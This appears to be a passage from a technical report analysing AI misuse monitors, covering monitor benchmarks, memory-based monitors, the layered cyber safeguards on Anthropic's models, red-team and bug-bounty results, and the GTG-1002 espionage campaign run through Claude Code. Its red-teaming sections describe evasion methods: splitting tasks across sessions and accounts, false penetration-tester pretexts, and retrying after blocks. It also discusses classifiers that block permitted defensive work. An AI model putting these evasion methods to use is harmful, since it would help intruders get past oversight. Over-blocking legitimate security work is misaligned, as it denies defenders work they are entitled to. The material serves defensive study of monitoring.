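For a provider that wants to prevent an intrusion, a flag during preparation may be better than one in the window. If early flags count as successes, the quotation monitor caught 90% of harmful sessions before the agent achieved the goal, and the action monitor caught 95%. Alfano and colleagues likewise counted flags before and during the first harmful step together when they tested the Iris probe.

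But preparation is also the stage at which an attack looks most like legitimate work. For example, a request to draft a phishing email may come from a company that sends fake ones to its own staff as training. An investigator who receives a flag at this stage has less evidence, and automatic blocking would stop the training exercise too. Early flags are therefore more useful for starting a closer check than for cutting off the user.

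### Requests that the agent refuses

Pramod and colleagues also made 1,644 copies of harmful sessions in which the agent refuses at some point, ending the session. If the agent refuses at the first harmful step, it has done nothing harmful, so the researchers count any flag as a false alarm. Monitors that judge actions flagged 28% to 48% of these sessions with most models, while the whole-session monitor flagged 82% to 99% with nearly every model. The whole-session monitor usually gave the refusal a score of 8 or 9 out of 10, apparently because a refusal that mentions fraud confirms that the tasks were about fraud.

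Whether these are mistakes depends on what the provider does with a flag. Blocking a session that the agent has just ended achieves nothing. But an investigator deciding whether to ban an account would want to know that its owner had asked for help with fraud, even if the agent refused.

### What the benchmark leaves out

The benchmark's largest omission is work spread over separate sessions. Every harmful task happens in one conversation, so the monitors never have to connect evidence across sessions, accounts or providers, as they would have to do to catch an attacker who divided the work that way. Pramod and colleagues describe tasks spread across sessions as a natural next subject.

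The harmless sessions are ordinary multi-step tasks, so the false-positive rates don't show how often the monitors would interrupt authorised penetration tests.

The researchers also gave Gemma each task's overall goal when it wrote the agent's side of the session, which may have made the agent's behaviour more revealing than a really deceived agent's would be. When they regenerated 50 harmful sessions without giving Gemma the goal, the whole-session monitor did about as well as before. But 34 of its 40 first alarms were on the user's messages, which were the same in both versions, so this check provides little evidence about monitors that judge actions.

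The start of the window is also uncertain. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 chose the message where it begins, and an OpenAI model that labelled 40 of the same sessions chose the same message in 27 of them.

Finally, the sessions are fixed recordings. When the researchers had Gemma reword the agent's explanations in 40 sessions that the action monitor had caught, the monitor missed only one. But a real attacker could also change the agent's actions, which the rewording left unchanged.

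### Monitors that remember earlier sessions

A stateful monitor stores earlier activity and uses it to judge new requests. Most of the monitors described so far keep some memory within a session, but none carries it over to the next. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) found in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* that a monitor that linked a user's separate conversations improved detection but was still often defeated.

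Later tests show how much a monitor can miss without such a memory. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) tested agents built on nine models with two harmful goals, making a phishing kit and making an incendiary device. The agents produced at least half of what the attacker needed in 26% of attempts when the whole task took place in one session, and in 37% when it was spread over several. Splitting the task therefore also made the models' own refusals less protective, although a few models were no easier to misuse this way.

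The two researchers then compared three monitors on 336 cases, half of them attacks:

- A monitor that judged each session separately caught 44.6% of the attacks.
- One that collected the 20 most suspicious messages from all of a user's sessions and judged them together caught 72.0%.
- Magnet, the monitor that Isak and Dressman propose, caught 75.0%.

Magnet uses an expert-written list of the components that each kind of attack requires. After each session, a language model checks what the agent produced for these components. Magnet adds any that are present to an inventory for that user and raises an alarm once the inventory contains enough components of any one attack. It ignores the user's stated reasons, which are easy to fake. However, it can detect only the kinds of attack that the experts have already broken down into components.

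The published precision figures imply that false alarms rose along with recall. The monitor without a memory wrongly flagged about 3 of the 168 harmless cases, while Magnet flagged 6 and the other monitor with a memory flagged 7. Some of these cases were failed attacks, so a few of the flags may have been reasonable. Even so, Magnet's false alarm rate of 3.6% would be far too high for automatic bans across a provider's whole user base.

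### Looking across accounts

Magnet assumes that an attacker keeps the same account. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, tested a monitor that looks for related activity across all accounts, in three steps:

1. An ordinary monitor gives each request a suspicion score.
2. Software converts the request and its context into a list of numbers that represents the meaning, and groups it with similar activity from other users.
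3. When a request looks suspicious enough, or a group has collected enough suspicious activity from different sessions, a language model reads the most suspicious items together and decides whether they belong to an attack.

Most requests never reach the third step, so the monitor adds almost no delay for about 99% of traffic.

The attacks in the test were difficult exercises from hacking competitions, hidden among harmless coding and web sessions. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the monitor caught 81% to 87% of the attacks and wrongly refused something in 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. The same language model judging one conversation at a time caught 75% at a similar false-positive rate. With a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one, and at a false-positive rate of 1.5%, the monitor caught 66% of the attacks and the model judging one conversation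 at a time caught 55%.

The monitor also detected harmful tasks sooner. At a looser setting, its slowest detections came after about 25 harmful steps, compared with 37 for the ordinary monitor.

These results are less reassuring than they look, because an attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any one of its harmful requests, even if the others went through. Brown and colleagues also report that the monitor's advantage narrows as the volume of harmless traffic becomes very large, and real traffic probably contains far more than a hundred harmless conversations for each harmful one.

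A more extreme design, *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), uses no account information. It relies on software trained to place requests that serve the same harmful goal close together, even when their wording has little in common. TwinGate stores all users' past requests and blocks a new one that falls close enough to an earlier one. To reduce false alarms, a second check looks for an almost identical earlier request and repeats the decision made then.

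TwinGate blocked at least one step of about 77% of the harmful tasks in the test, with a false-positive rate below 0.2%. On average, the first block came at the second or third request. When a block required three similar earlier requests instead of one, the share of harmful tasks caught fell to 51% and the first block came at about the fourth request. The test used written questions on many harmful subjects, so it doesn't show how well the method would work on agents carrying out intrusions.

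TwinGate's false-positive rate is much lower than the other monitors', but that rate is per request, so a heavy user could still run a substantial risk of being wrongly blocked.

### What a memory requires

A stateful monitor needs a stored history, so providers can't use one for business customers whose agreements prevent them from keeping conversations, unless they can keep a reduced record, such as Magnet's list of components.

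A monitor also needs a reliable way to tell which sessions belong together. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, show that attacks get through when the monitor misses links, and that wrong links make harmless users look like attackers. An account name is the simplest link, but it fails when one attacker uses several accounts or when many employees share one. Brown and colleagues' monitor links sessions by similar content, which can connect separate accounts but can also group strangers working on the same subject. A company that links only its own sessions still misses the steps an attacker takes with another provider.

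### Why a longer memory raises more false alarms

Harmless users also accumulate suspicious-looking material over time. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm once a user's history contains three particular components of an attack, and each component turns up by chance in 2% of a harmless developer's sessions. If these chances are independent, the probability that all three have appeared after *n* sessions is

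(1 − 0.98^n)^3

In an invented example, the chance that a monitor has wrongly flagged a harmless developer is 0.6% after 10 sessions, 26% after 50 and 95% after 200. The chance rises with more sessions for any monitor that adds evidence and never removes it. Isak and Dressman mixed harmless sessions into attackers' histories and found that the results changed little, but this test doesn't measure how often a monitor would flag a harmless developer over a year.

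Brown and colleagues ran into a similar problem when six people spent two months trying to defeat their monitor. Ambiguous examples stayed in its memory too long and caused many false alarms. In response, the researchers removed duplicates and showed the language model only the most suspicious items in each group.

A provider could also let old evidence expire. In the invented example, limiting the monitor's memory to the last 10 sessions would hold the chance of a false alarm at any given moment to 0.6%, but the monitor would miss an attacker whose steps were more than 10 sessions apart.

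## The cyber safeguards on Claude Fable

Claude Fable is the publicly available version of Anthropic's most capable language model. Claude Mythos is the same model with looser safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and is available only to vetted users. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that it offers Fable to everyone because Fable's safeguards protect against misuse. If the safeguards fail to recognise an attacker, the attacker can use a model that can write working exploits for web browsers.

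Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) says the US government imposed export controls in response to a reported way around the safeguards. Anthropic withdrew the model and brought it back on 1 July with an improved classifier. Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November.

### A probe, a classifier and a weaker model

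Fable's cyber safeguards are a cascade of the kind that Kramár and colleagues tested on Gemini. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a request goes through these steps:

1. A probe reads the model's internal activations on all traffic.
2. The probe passes anything suspicious to an LLM classifier that Anthropic trained for this purpose.
3. The classifier's judgement and the probe's verdict together determine whether the system blocks the conversation.
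4. On most interfaces, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, then answers instead of Fable.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes the same design but calls the traffic that the probe passes on "cyber related" instead of suspicious. If the new wording reflects a real change, the probe's task is easier because it only has to recognise the subject, and the slower classifier makes all the hard judgements about harm. Requests from an attacker who hides a bad purpose, but not the fact that the work concerns hacking, would still reach the classifier.

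To train the classifiers, Anthropic collected conversations that broke its cyber rules and altered them to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most. (A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards.) Anthropic then repeatedly added new attacks that its own automated attackers generated. It gave the most weight to long agentic tasks because these make large-scale abuse possible.

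When the classifiers block a request in Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user is told which model wrote the answer. API customers get this fallback only if they set it up. Attackers can also get an answer this way, but from a model that is much worse at the most dangerous work. In Anthropic's test of writing exploits for known flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. The classifiers fired across all of Anthropic's tests of hacking ability, so the company concluded that Fable gives attackers no more help than Opus 4.8 does, but this conclusion holds only as long as the classifiers fire.

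### What the classifiers should block

Anthropic published detailed examples for each of its four categories of cyber use when Fable 5 returned in July.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Software that wipes disks, sabotage of power or water systems, evading antivirus software | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Guessing or stealing passwords, moving between machines on a network, testing industrial control systems | Block it until Anthropic can better limit access to known good users |
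| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, reading logs, responding to an incident, taking malware apart to study it | Allow all of it |

The prohibited uses all help attackers far more than defenders. Anthropic blocks the high-risk uses for general users because it can't check who is asking.

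The cyber classifiers don't cover fraud, or social engineering (tricking people into giving away information or access) that involves no malware, though Anthropic has separate classifiers for some of these subjects. Several of the phishing tasks in Pramod and colleagues' benchmark would therefore probably fall outside Fable's cyber safeguards, and a perfect score on cyber misuse would not measure performance on them.

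### Source code and compiled programs

Finding a vulnerability is the first step in both fixing and exploiting it. Anthropic never meant to block all vulnerability finding, citing the security community's long-held view that defenders gain more than attackers when researchers find flaws and disclose them responsibly. In July, its rule for Fable 5 was to block only "high-uplift" finding, meaning the discovery of flaws that other widely available models could not find. Anthropic prohibited automatic exploit writing entirely.

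That rule is difficult to apply during a session because nobody knows how hard a flaw is to find until somebody has found it. How hard the flaw is to find also changes whenever a rival company releases a better model.

Fable 5.1 has a simpler rule, which Anthropic had already adopted for Claude Opus 5. Any user may look for vulnerabilities in source code, the text that programmers write, but the classifiers block the same search in compiled binaries, the machine instructions that software companies ship to customers. Anthropic reasons that a program's defenders usually have its source code, while attackers often have only the binary.

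The new rule's great advantage is that a monitor can check from the session whether the user has supplied source code or machine instructions. It can't check whether the user has permission to test the program. However, the rule is only a rough guide to purpose. Attackers can read open-source code as easily as anyone else, and a hospital checking an old medical device may have only the binary. Anthropic acknowledges that some people search binaries for innocent reasons, but blocks them anyway.

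The rule is also in tension with the benign category, which includes reverse-engineering malware. Malware analysts work mostly on binaries, and many of their early steps look the same as a search for vulnerabilities, so some false alarms are probably unavoidable.

### Tests on known examples

ExploitBench is a set of 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and up to 300 turns to build an exploit. Anthropic reports that Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts (99.3%), after 27 turns on average.

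Recall is excellent, but blocking is slow. The classifiers should block every attempt to write an exploit, since this is high-risk dual use, but the model typically worked for 27 turns before they did. The early turns may have been harmless preparation, such as reading code and running the program. The average doesn't show how much useful work the model finished in the slower cases.

Anthropic tested the classifiers for Fable 5.1 on harmful examples from all the prohibited and high-risk categories. The classifiers "fully saturate" the test, meaning they flagged nearly every example, so the test can't measure further improvement.

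A perfect score on a test does allow a limited conclusion. If a detector catches all of *n* independent examples, we can be 95% confident that its true miss rate *m* on examples of the same kind satisfies

(1 − m)^n ≥ 0.05, or roughly m ≤ 3/n

With 1,000 examples, for instance, the miss rate is probably below 0.3%. But the formula applies only to new cases that resemble the test cases as closely as the test cases resemble one another. Anthropic wrote the categories, trained the classifiers to recognise them, and tested the classifiers on those same categories, so the score doesn't measure whether they could catch a kind of attack that nobody at the company had thought of.

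This test also measures recall without counting false alarms, so a classifier that blocked every conversation about computer security would saturate it too.

Fable 5 resisted publicly known jailbreaks better than a new one. One outside partner tried harmful single requests with 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and the model complied with none. Within a few hours, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, developed a new jailbreak that got the model to answer single offensive cyber questions.

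### Attempts to break the safeguards on Fable 5

For most of its adversarial tests, Anthropic wrote a series of realistic offensive tasks, such as exploiting a flaw or building ransomware. It kept the tasks within the ability of its older models, so that failure to complete one would reflect the safeguards and not a lack of skill. Some testers attacked Fable 5, while others attacked Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards.

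| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per attempt | 5% of tasks completed |
| UK AISI | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions, then some multi-step malicious work, but no reliable completion of long tasks |
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | Two tasks completed |
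| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | None completed |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt one earlier method | A Firefox exploit, plus several simpler tasks |
| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours | None completed |

In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders for successful attacks. Gray Swan ran both of these with Anthropic. Anthropic engaged the companies Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs as testers.

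The automated attacker is a version of Opus 4.7 without safety training. When the safeguards block a step, it can undo that step and try something else. It completed 57% of the tasks against Opus 4.8 with that model's ordinary safeguards, and 73% against Opus 4.7. Anthropic doesn't regard the remaining 5% as a significant weakness, because some of the tasks were simple and dual-use.

That explanation is plausible, and the two successes in the public bounty were also on simpler, more dual-use tasks. But simple tasks may be the hardest for a monitor to catch, since they leave less evidence. 10a Labs observed that the classifiers reacted to the overall pattern of an operation once enough pieces had appeared together, so an attacker who needs only one small piece may never trigger them.

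The drop from 57% to 5% reflects more than better detection. Fable 5 has a wider safety margin than earlier models, so it blocks some requests that Opus 4.8 would recognise correctly and allow. The test also covers the whole system, including the model's own refusals. On the other hand, the attacker in the test could be blocked repeatedly without losing its account, whereas a real attacker might lose theirs.

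The bounty results call for similar caution. Participants had no API access, so they couldn't automate their attacks on a large scale, and they couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. Anthropic's automated attacker could, and it did better.

AISI's preliminary findings give a sense of what a skilled team can do, but the institute warned against using its testing time to measure how strong the safeguards are. Anthropic expects the classifiers to withstand only several days of continuous attack by top experts, and promises to update them quickly if a universal jailbreak (one that works on most or all cyber tasks) becomes public. None of the testers had found one by the release. If Anthropic's estimate is right, the safeguards' reliability over a year depends heavily on how fast the company notices a new jailbreak and repairs the classifiers.

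### The bypass reported in June

The report that led to Fable 5's withdrawal was the first public test of such a repair. Anthropic argued that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work, which the safeguards blocked as a precaution. The report included a demonstration of how to exploit one vulnerability, but every other model Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7.

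Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, Poireault reports. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The 99% figure also covers only a technique that Anthropic had already studied.

The episode led Anthropic to propose a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Anthropic scores each jailbreak on four criteria: how much it adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. The total gives a level from 0 to 4 (critical). A jailbreak that adds nothing to what attackers already have is rated level 0, whatever its other scores.

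The scale compares a jailbreak with the tools available at the time, so its severity score can fall even if nobody fixes it. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used piece of software. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have scored high. Today it would score 0, since every scanner detects the flaw. The score is a sensible measure of how much harm one model adds, but a poor measure of how well the monitoring works, because the classifier fails in the same way in both cases.

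### Tests of Fable 5.1

By September, Anthropic had improved its automated attacker's test by removing two tasks and adding seven. The tasks included encrypting a victim's files for ransom, copying data out of a network and exploiting real flaws. Software checked whether the attacker had achieved each goal. Anthropic ran the test eight times on each model and found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5. The result is mildly encouraging, because Fable 5.1 was more capable and its classifiers were less restrictive.

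Trajectory Labs spent roughly 74 hours testing Fable 5.1 and sent it more than 6,500 requests. Its testers tried to reproduce exploits for publicly documented flaws but never got a complete working exploit from Fable alone. They found no universal jailbreak, but they reported 11 possible breaks. A review found that one of these involved finding and fixing a flaw, which the rules allow.

The other ten were cases of task decomposition, in which the testers split the work into requests that Anthropic's policy permits and didn't reveal the target or the overall goal to Fable. When a request did state the goal, the safeguards blocked it. Six of the ten sessions produced no working exploit. In the other four, the testers produced one using a second, weaker model, which supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models would do about as well without Fable.

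These ten cases matter more for the reliability of monitoring than their modest results suggest, because making the classifiers more accurate at judging such requests wouldn't help. Every request they let through was permissible under their rules. In one of the four successful cases, the testers had also spread parts of the work over separate conversations, which is the problem that the stateful monitors of Brown and colleagues address. And since the weaker model did part of the job, even a monitor with a complete record of Fable's traffic would have captured only some of the attack.

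Other testers had less success. 10a Labs ran more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan's Shade, the automated attacker that Alfano and colleagues used against Beam, found and demonstrated flaws in some of 24 code files, which the rules allow, but produced no working exploits. It also tried to get answers to 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions, and got useful answers to two, both dual-use.

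Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1. This does not rule out jailbreaks that rank lower on Anthropic's severity scale. The company describes the safeguards on Fable 5.2 as equally robust, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026).

### How often the safeguards interrupt harmless work

When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic said it had tuned the safeguards conservatively and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) puts the average at less than 5% of sessions. This figure covers all the new classifiers, which also screen for risky biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model, and work on rival frontier models.

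A trigger rate includes correct triggers, but if misuse is rare, it is nearly the same as the false-positive rate. A 5% trigger rate would interrupt 50,000 of every million sessions. If 100 of those million sessions were malicious, as in the earlier invented example, only 0.2% of the interruptions would involve an attacker, even if the safeguards caught all 100.

Anthropic defines a false positive more narrowly, as a block on a use that the classifier isn't supposed to block. The classifiers are working as Anthropic intended when they stop an authorised penetration test, so the block doesn't count as a false positive, even though it interrupts legitimate work. A falling false-positive rate can therefore leave some of the people whom blocks affect most no better off.

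The number of blocks has fallen with each version. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cyber interventions per session with Fable 5.1. Pogorelec reports that in early tests of Fable 5.2 on Anthropic's apps, cyber blocks fell by about another 60% and all blocks by about 55%. If both reductions applied to the same users, 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the original cyber blocks would remain. The figure is probably higher for many users, since the first reduction applied only to some.

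The drop in blocks may have several causes. The classifiers may have become more accurate. The rules also became looser, because Fable 5.1 allows everyone to search source code for vulnerabilities. Some security workers may have taken their work elsewhere, which would reduce the number of blocks without any improvement in the safeguards.

A better measure is how often a classifier blocks the same set of defensive tasks. Anthropic ran two such comparisons for Fable 5.1:

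- For defensive coding, it took cyber-related traffic from Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and had a language model pick out the sessions that were purely defensive. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of them than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, a smaller model.
- For vulnerability finding, it sampled traffic that its monitoring probes had picked up, and a language model graded it. Fable 5.1 blocked less of the defensive work on source code than Fable 5 and about as much as Opus 5.

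Both comparisons show the classifiers improving on real work, which is more informative than invented examples. But a language model decided what counted as defensive by applying Anthropic's policy, so the sample would exclude any legitimate task that the policy forbids. Traffic from Opus users may also be easier than what security workers would bring to Fable, the stronger model.

Soon after the launch, security researchers complained that tasks as simple as analysing code set off the filters, according to *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité*, an article on the French site Developpez.com. Some considered the filters reason enough not to use the model. The article describes the filters as keyword-based, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account of the design and with 10a Labs' observation that the classifiers recognised more than risky words.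 But researchers who see only that a harmless request failed can't easily tell why, and their complaint may be valid even if that explanation is wrong.

The safeguards also affected programmers outside security. The blogger paddo (2026) points out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands. The two are the same model, but the cyber safeguards had fired on tasks that had nothing to do with hacking.

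### What the false alarms cost

The most direct harm from the safeguards is that people do some defensive work worse, later or not at all. How much a defender loses when the fallback model answers instead depends on the task. In Anthropic's test on 228 open-source projects with safeguards off, Mythos 5 crashed 80.0% of the targets and Opus 4.8 crashed 61.5%. A defender whose search for flaws goes to Opus 4.8 would therefore miss almost a quarter of what Mythos 5 would find. Opus 5, released in July, crashed 79.4% in a later Anthropic test, so for this kind of work a blocked user might do better to switch to it than to accept the automatic fallback.

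The loss is greater for people who write exploits to prove that a flaw is dangerous. In September's version of the Firefox test, Mythos 5.1 wrote a working exploit in 98.0% of trials and Opus 5 in 52.4%. Penetration testers routinely write such exploits, and Fable deliberately blocks this work, so Anthropic lets verified defenders apply for looser safeguards.

As the models improve, safeguards that wrongly turn a defender away leave more flaws for attackers to discover. Pogorelec reports that Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Firefox maker Mozilla, told Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled the results of Mythos 5.1 in its searches for flaws. An unnamed security firm said that every other frontier model it tested had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity*, raised the same problem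 about the June withdrawal, which took Fable away from everyone.

False alarms may also drive users to other models. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. This is one person's impression, and his company benefits when customers use several models. Still, the idea is reasonable, since a security worker who moves to an open model on private hardware avoids both the false alarms and the monitoring.

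Losing honest users both helps and harms the reliability of monitoring. It removes many of the sessions most likely to cause false alarms, but it also deprives the company of examples of legitimate security work, which it needs to teach its classifiers to distinguish such work from misuse. Driving attackers away is part of the safeguards' purpose, provided the attackers move to weaker models.

A third drawback is the time human reviewers would need. If a provider had people spend five minutes checking each interruption, a trigger rate of 5% would require about 4,200 hours of review per million sessions, or two years of one person's full-time work. Software therefore has to make nearly all these decisions, and when it blocks an innocent user, there is usually no person to reconsider the decision at the time. People can review only the few cases that might lead to something more serious.

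The most serious consequence for a user is a wrongful ban. The fallback to Opus 4.8 helps because it gives Anthropic a much milder response than closing an account. An error rate of a few per cent is tolerable when each error means a somewhat worse answer, but not when it means a customer loses the account and any work that depended on it. But if blocks count as evidence against an account, a penetration tester could still risk a ban, since they could collect dozens of blocks in a week.

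Customers also give up some privacy under Fable's safeguards. Users have to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days, so investigators can review it after an incident (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

### The dispute over the safety margin

Anthropic justifies Fable's wide safety margin by pointing to the model's hacking skill. An attacker whom the safeguards miss can do more damage with a model that is better at hacking, so the company accepts more false alarms to miss fewer attackers. It describes the margin as temporary, lasting until it has made the classifiers more robust and accurate.

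A simple calculation shows the logic. Let *p* be the probability that a request is harmful, *M* the cost of allowing a harmful request and *F* the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking is the better choice when the expected cost of allowing the request is higher, that is, when p × M > (1 − p) × F. This gives

p > F / (F + M)

If a missed attack does 1,000 times as much harm as a false alarm, the provider should block any request with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. If a more capable model doubles the harm from a missed attack, the threshold falls to about 0.05%. The fallback lowers it further, because a weaker answer hurts the user less than no answer. With numbers like these, a careful provider would be right to block requests even though most of the blocked ones would be harmless.

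The critics can accept the formula but dispute the values of *F* and *M*. *F* includes more than one user's annoyance, because a flaw that a defender fails to find may later harm many other people. *M* should count only the harm that blocking prevents, which is very little if an attacker can get the same help from another model.

Anthropic's response to the June report supports the critics on this last point. The company argued that the bypass was not dangerous because many other models could do the same thing. By that reasoning, blocking the work had provided little protection. Anthropic's decision to let all users run source-code searches suggests that it partly agrees.

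The critics' case is weaker for exploit writing, where Mythos 5 was ten times as successful as Opus 4.8 on Firefox. Here the blocks withhold an ability that attackers couldn't easily get elsewhere, so a wide margin makes more sense.

Experience since June suggests that much of the original margin was unnecessary. Cyber blocks fell sharply with Fable 5.1, and the safeguards held up about as well as before against Anthropic's automated attacker. But this evidence covers only attacks that Anthropic and its testers thought to try. An unfamiliar attack would be most likely to get through among requests near the edge of the margin, and tests using familiar attacks would not reveal the loss of protection there.

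### How OpenAI's safeguards differ

OpenAI's safeguards on GPT-6 Astra use similar parts in a different order. OpenAI runs its topical classifier first and adds a probe only for higher-risk uses, while Anthropic runs its probe first, on everything. When the systems detect a dangerous request, OpenAI's usually stops the answer, while Anthropic's usually hands the request to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic's approach is probably better for users with a legitimate purpose. It also gives attackers some help, but no more than Opus 4.8 would have given them anyway.

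The larger difference is in which users get the false alarms. Fable's wide margin applies to every general user, while Astra is strictest with accounts OpenAI considers higher risk. OpenAI's approach should cause fewer interruptions for the same protection, as long as it assesses accounts accurately. It works less well against an attacker whose new account has no history, and a penetration tester's history may look worse than an attacker's.

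The two companies' error rates are hard to compare because OpenAI tests its monitors on deliberately difficult cases, while Anthropic's figure of less than 5% covers all sessions, most of which have nothing to do with security. Anthropic also got GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 to produce the demonstration from the June report, which is the closest thing to a shared test. OpenAI's safeguards on those older models apparently allowed at least one task that Anthropic had meant Fable to block.

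## The espionage campaign found in September 2025

In September 2025, nine months before Fable's release, Anthropic found a group of real attackers, rather than hired testers, using its coding agent Claude Code to break into businesses and government agencies. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 (GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group") and attributes it to the Chinese state.

Nearly everything known about the case comes from Anthropic, which was also reporting on how well its own monitoring had worked. The fullest account is its *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Logan Graham, head of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, added details in sworn testimony to Congress, printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026).

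### What the group did

The group targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions, and VentureBeat puts the number at four.

The operators had built software that handed out tasks to many copies of Claude Code and tracked the results. After a person entered a target, Claude surveyed the target's network, looked for flaws, tested them, collected passwords and sorted through stolen data. People stepped in at perhaps four to six points per target, for example to approve the use of a flaw or decide which data to take.

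Anthropic estimates from the pace, volume and pattern of requests that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Graham compared this to a team of ten people managed by one operator. The estimate seems to leave out the building of the framework. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, described building it as the hardest part and the one that took the most human work.

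Some academics think the figure is too high. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen points out that Claude invented some credentials, which people then had to correct. Anthropic reports the same problem. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University thinks the account is plausible but probably overstated.

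The exact share matters less for monitoring than for the debate about autonomous hacking. If it was anywhere near 80%, most of the operation passed through Anthropic's computers, so the company had far more evidence than it would have had if the group had only asked Claude for advice.

### The order of events

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Unknown | The group opens its accounts and builds its framework |
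| At most two weeks before detection | First attack activity that Anthropic has confirmed |
| Mid-September 2025 | An automated system raises an alarm and investigators start work |
| The following ten days | Anthropic traces the operation, bans accounts as it finds them, notifies affected organisations and works with the authorities |
| 13 November 2025 | Anthropic publishes its account |
| 17 December 2025 | Graham testifies to Congress |

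Anthropic has not published the number of accounts, the dates the group opened them, or the dates of the successful intrusions. The two-week limit comes from Graham's testimony and is counted from the first confirmed offensive activity, so the group may have started earlier.

The group may have been active for longer. Klein told CyberScoop that it appeared to stop work for a Chinese holiday in the middle of the operation, but China had no public holiday between early June and 1 October that year. If Klein meant a public holiday, the group was probably using Claude well before September, perhaps to build its framework, or was still using it after the ten days of bans.

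Detection also did not end the operation immediately. Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, so some may have stayed active for days after detection. If the last ban came on the tenth day after detection, the group could have had up to 24 days of access after its first confirmed attack.

### What missed the attack and what caught it

Claude's trained refusals were the first safeguard to fail. The operators said they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing a client's defences, a claim Claude had no way to check. They also gave Claude narrow technical tasks without explaining the overall purpose.

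Individual requests also gave little evidence of misuse, because each task looked legitimate on its own. Pramod and colleagues later tested this kind of task decomposition, but GTG-1002's version was harder to detect. Each of their test sessions took place in one conversation, while GTG-1002 divided its work among many accounts and hid where its connections came from.

Anthropic already had several automated systems to detect hacking. Graham named cyber classifiers and YARA rules, which are written patterns that security teams use to recognise malware. He testified that one of these systems triggered an immediate human investigation, but did not say which. In its report, Anthropic attributes the detection to the "sustained nature of the attack", and Klein told VentureBeat that the attack pattern emerged "only in aggregate".

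These statements fit two different explanations. A system may have analysed a large amount of activity together and recognised an attack. Alternatively, a check on single requests may have raised the alarm simply because the group sent so many. Suppose such a check recognised only one in 1,000 of the group's requests, and each request had an independent chance of being recognised. The probability of at least one flag in 5,000 requests would be

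1 − 0.999^5000 ≈ 99.3%

On either explanation, the group's volume of activity led to its detection. A smaller operation using the same methods might have gone undetected for longer, or never been detected at all.

Starting from one alarm, the investigators linked the accounts to one another, identified the targets and worked out how far the group had got. They used Claude to analyse the enormous amount of data involved.

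Request speed alone would have been an unreliable signal of misuse. At its peak the group made thousands of requests, often several per second. (A shorter Anthropic summary originally said thousands per second, but the company corrected it the next day.) No human hacker could type that fast, so the speed suggests that software was sending the requests, but an ordinary developer running several coding agents can also produce a rapid stream of requests.

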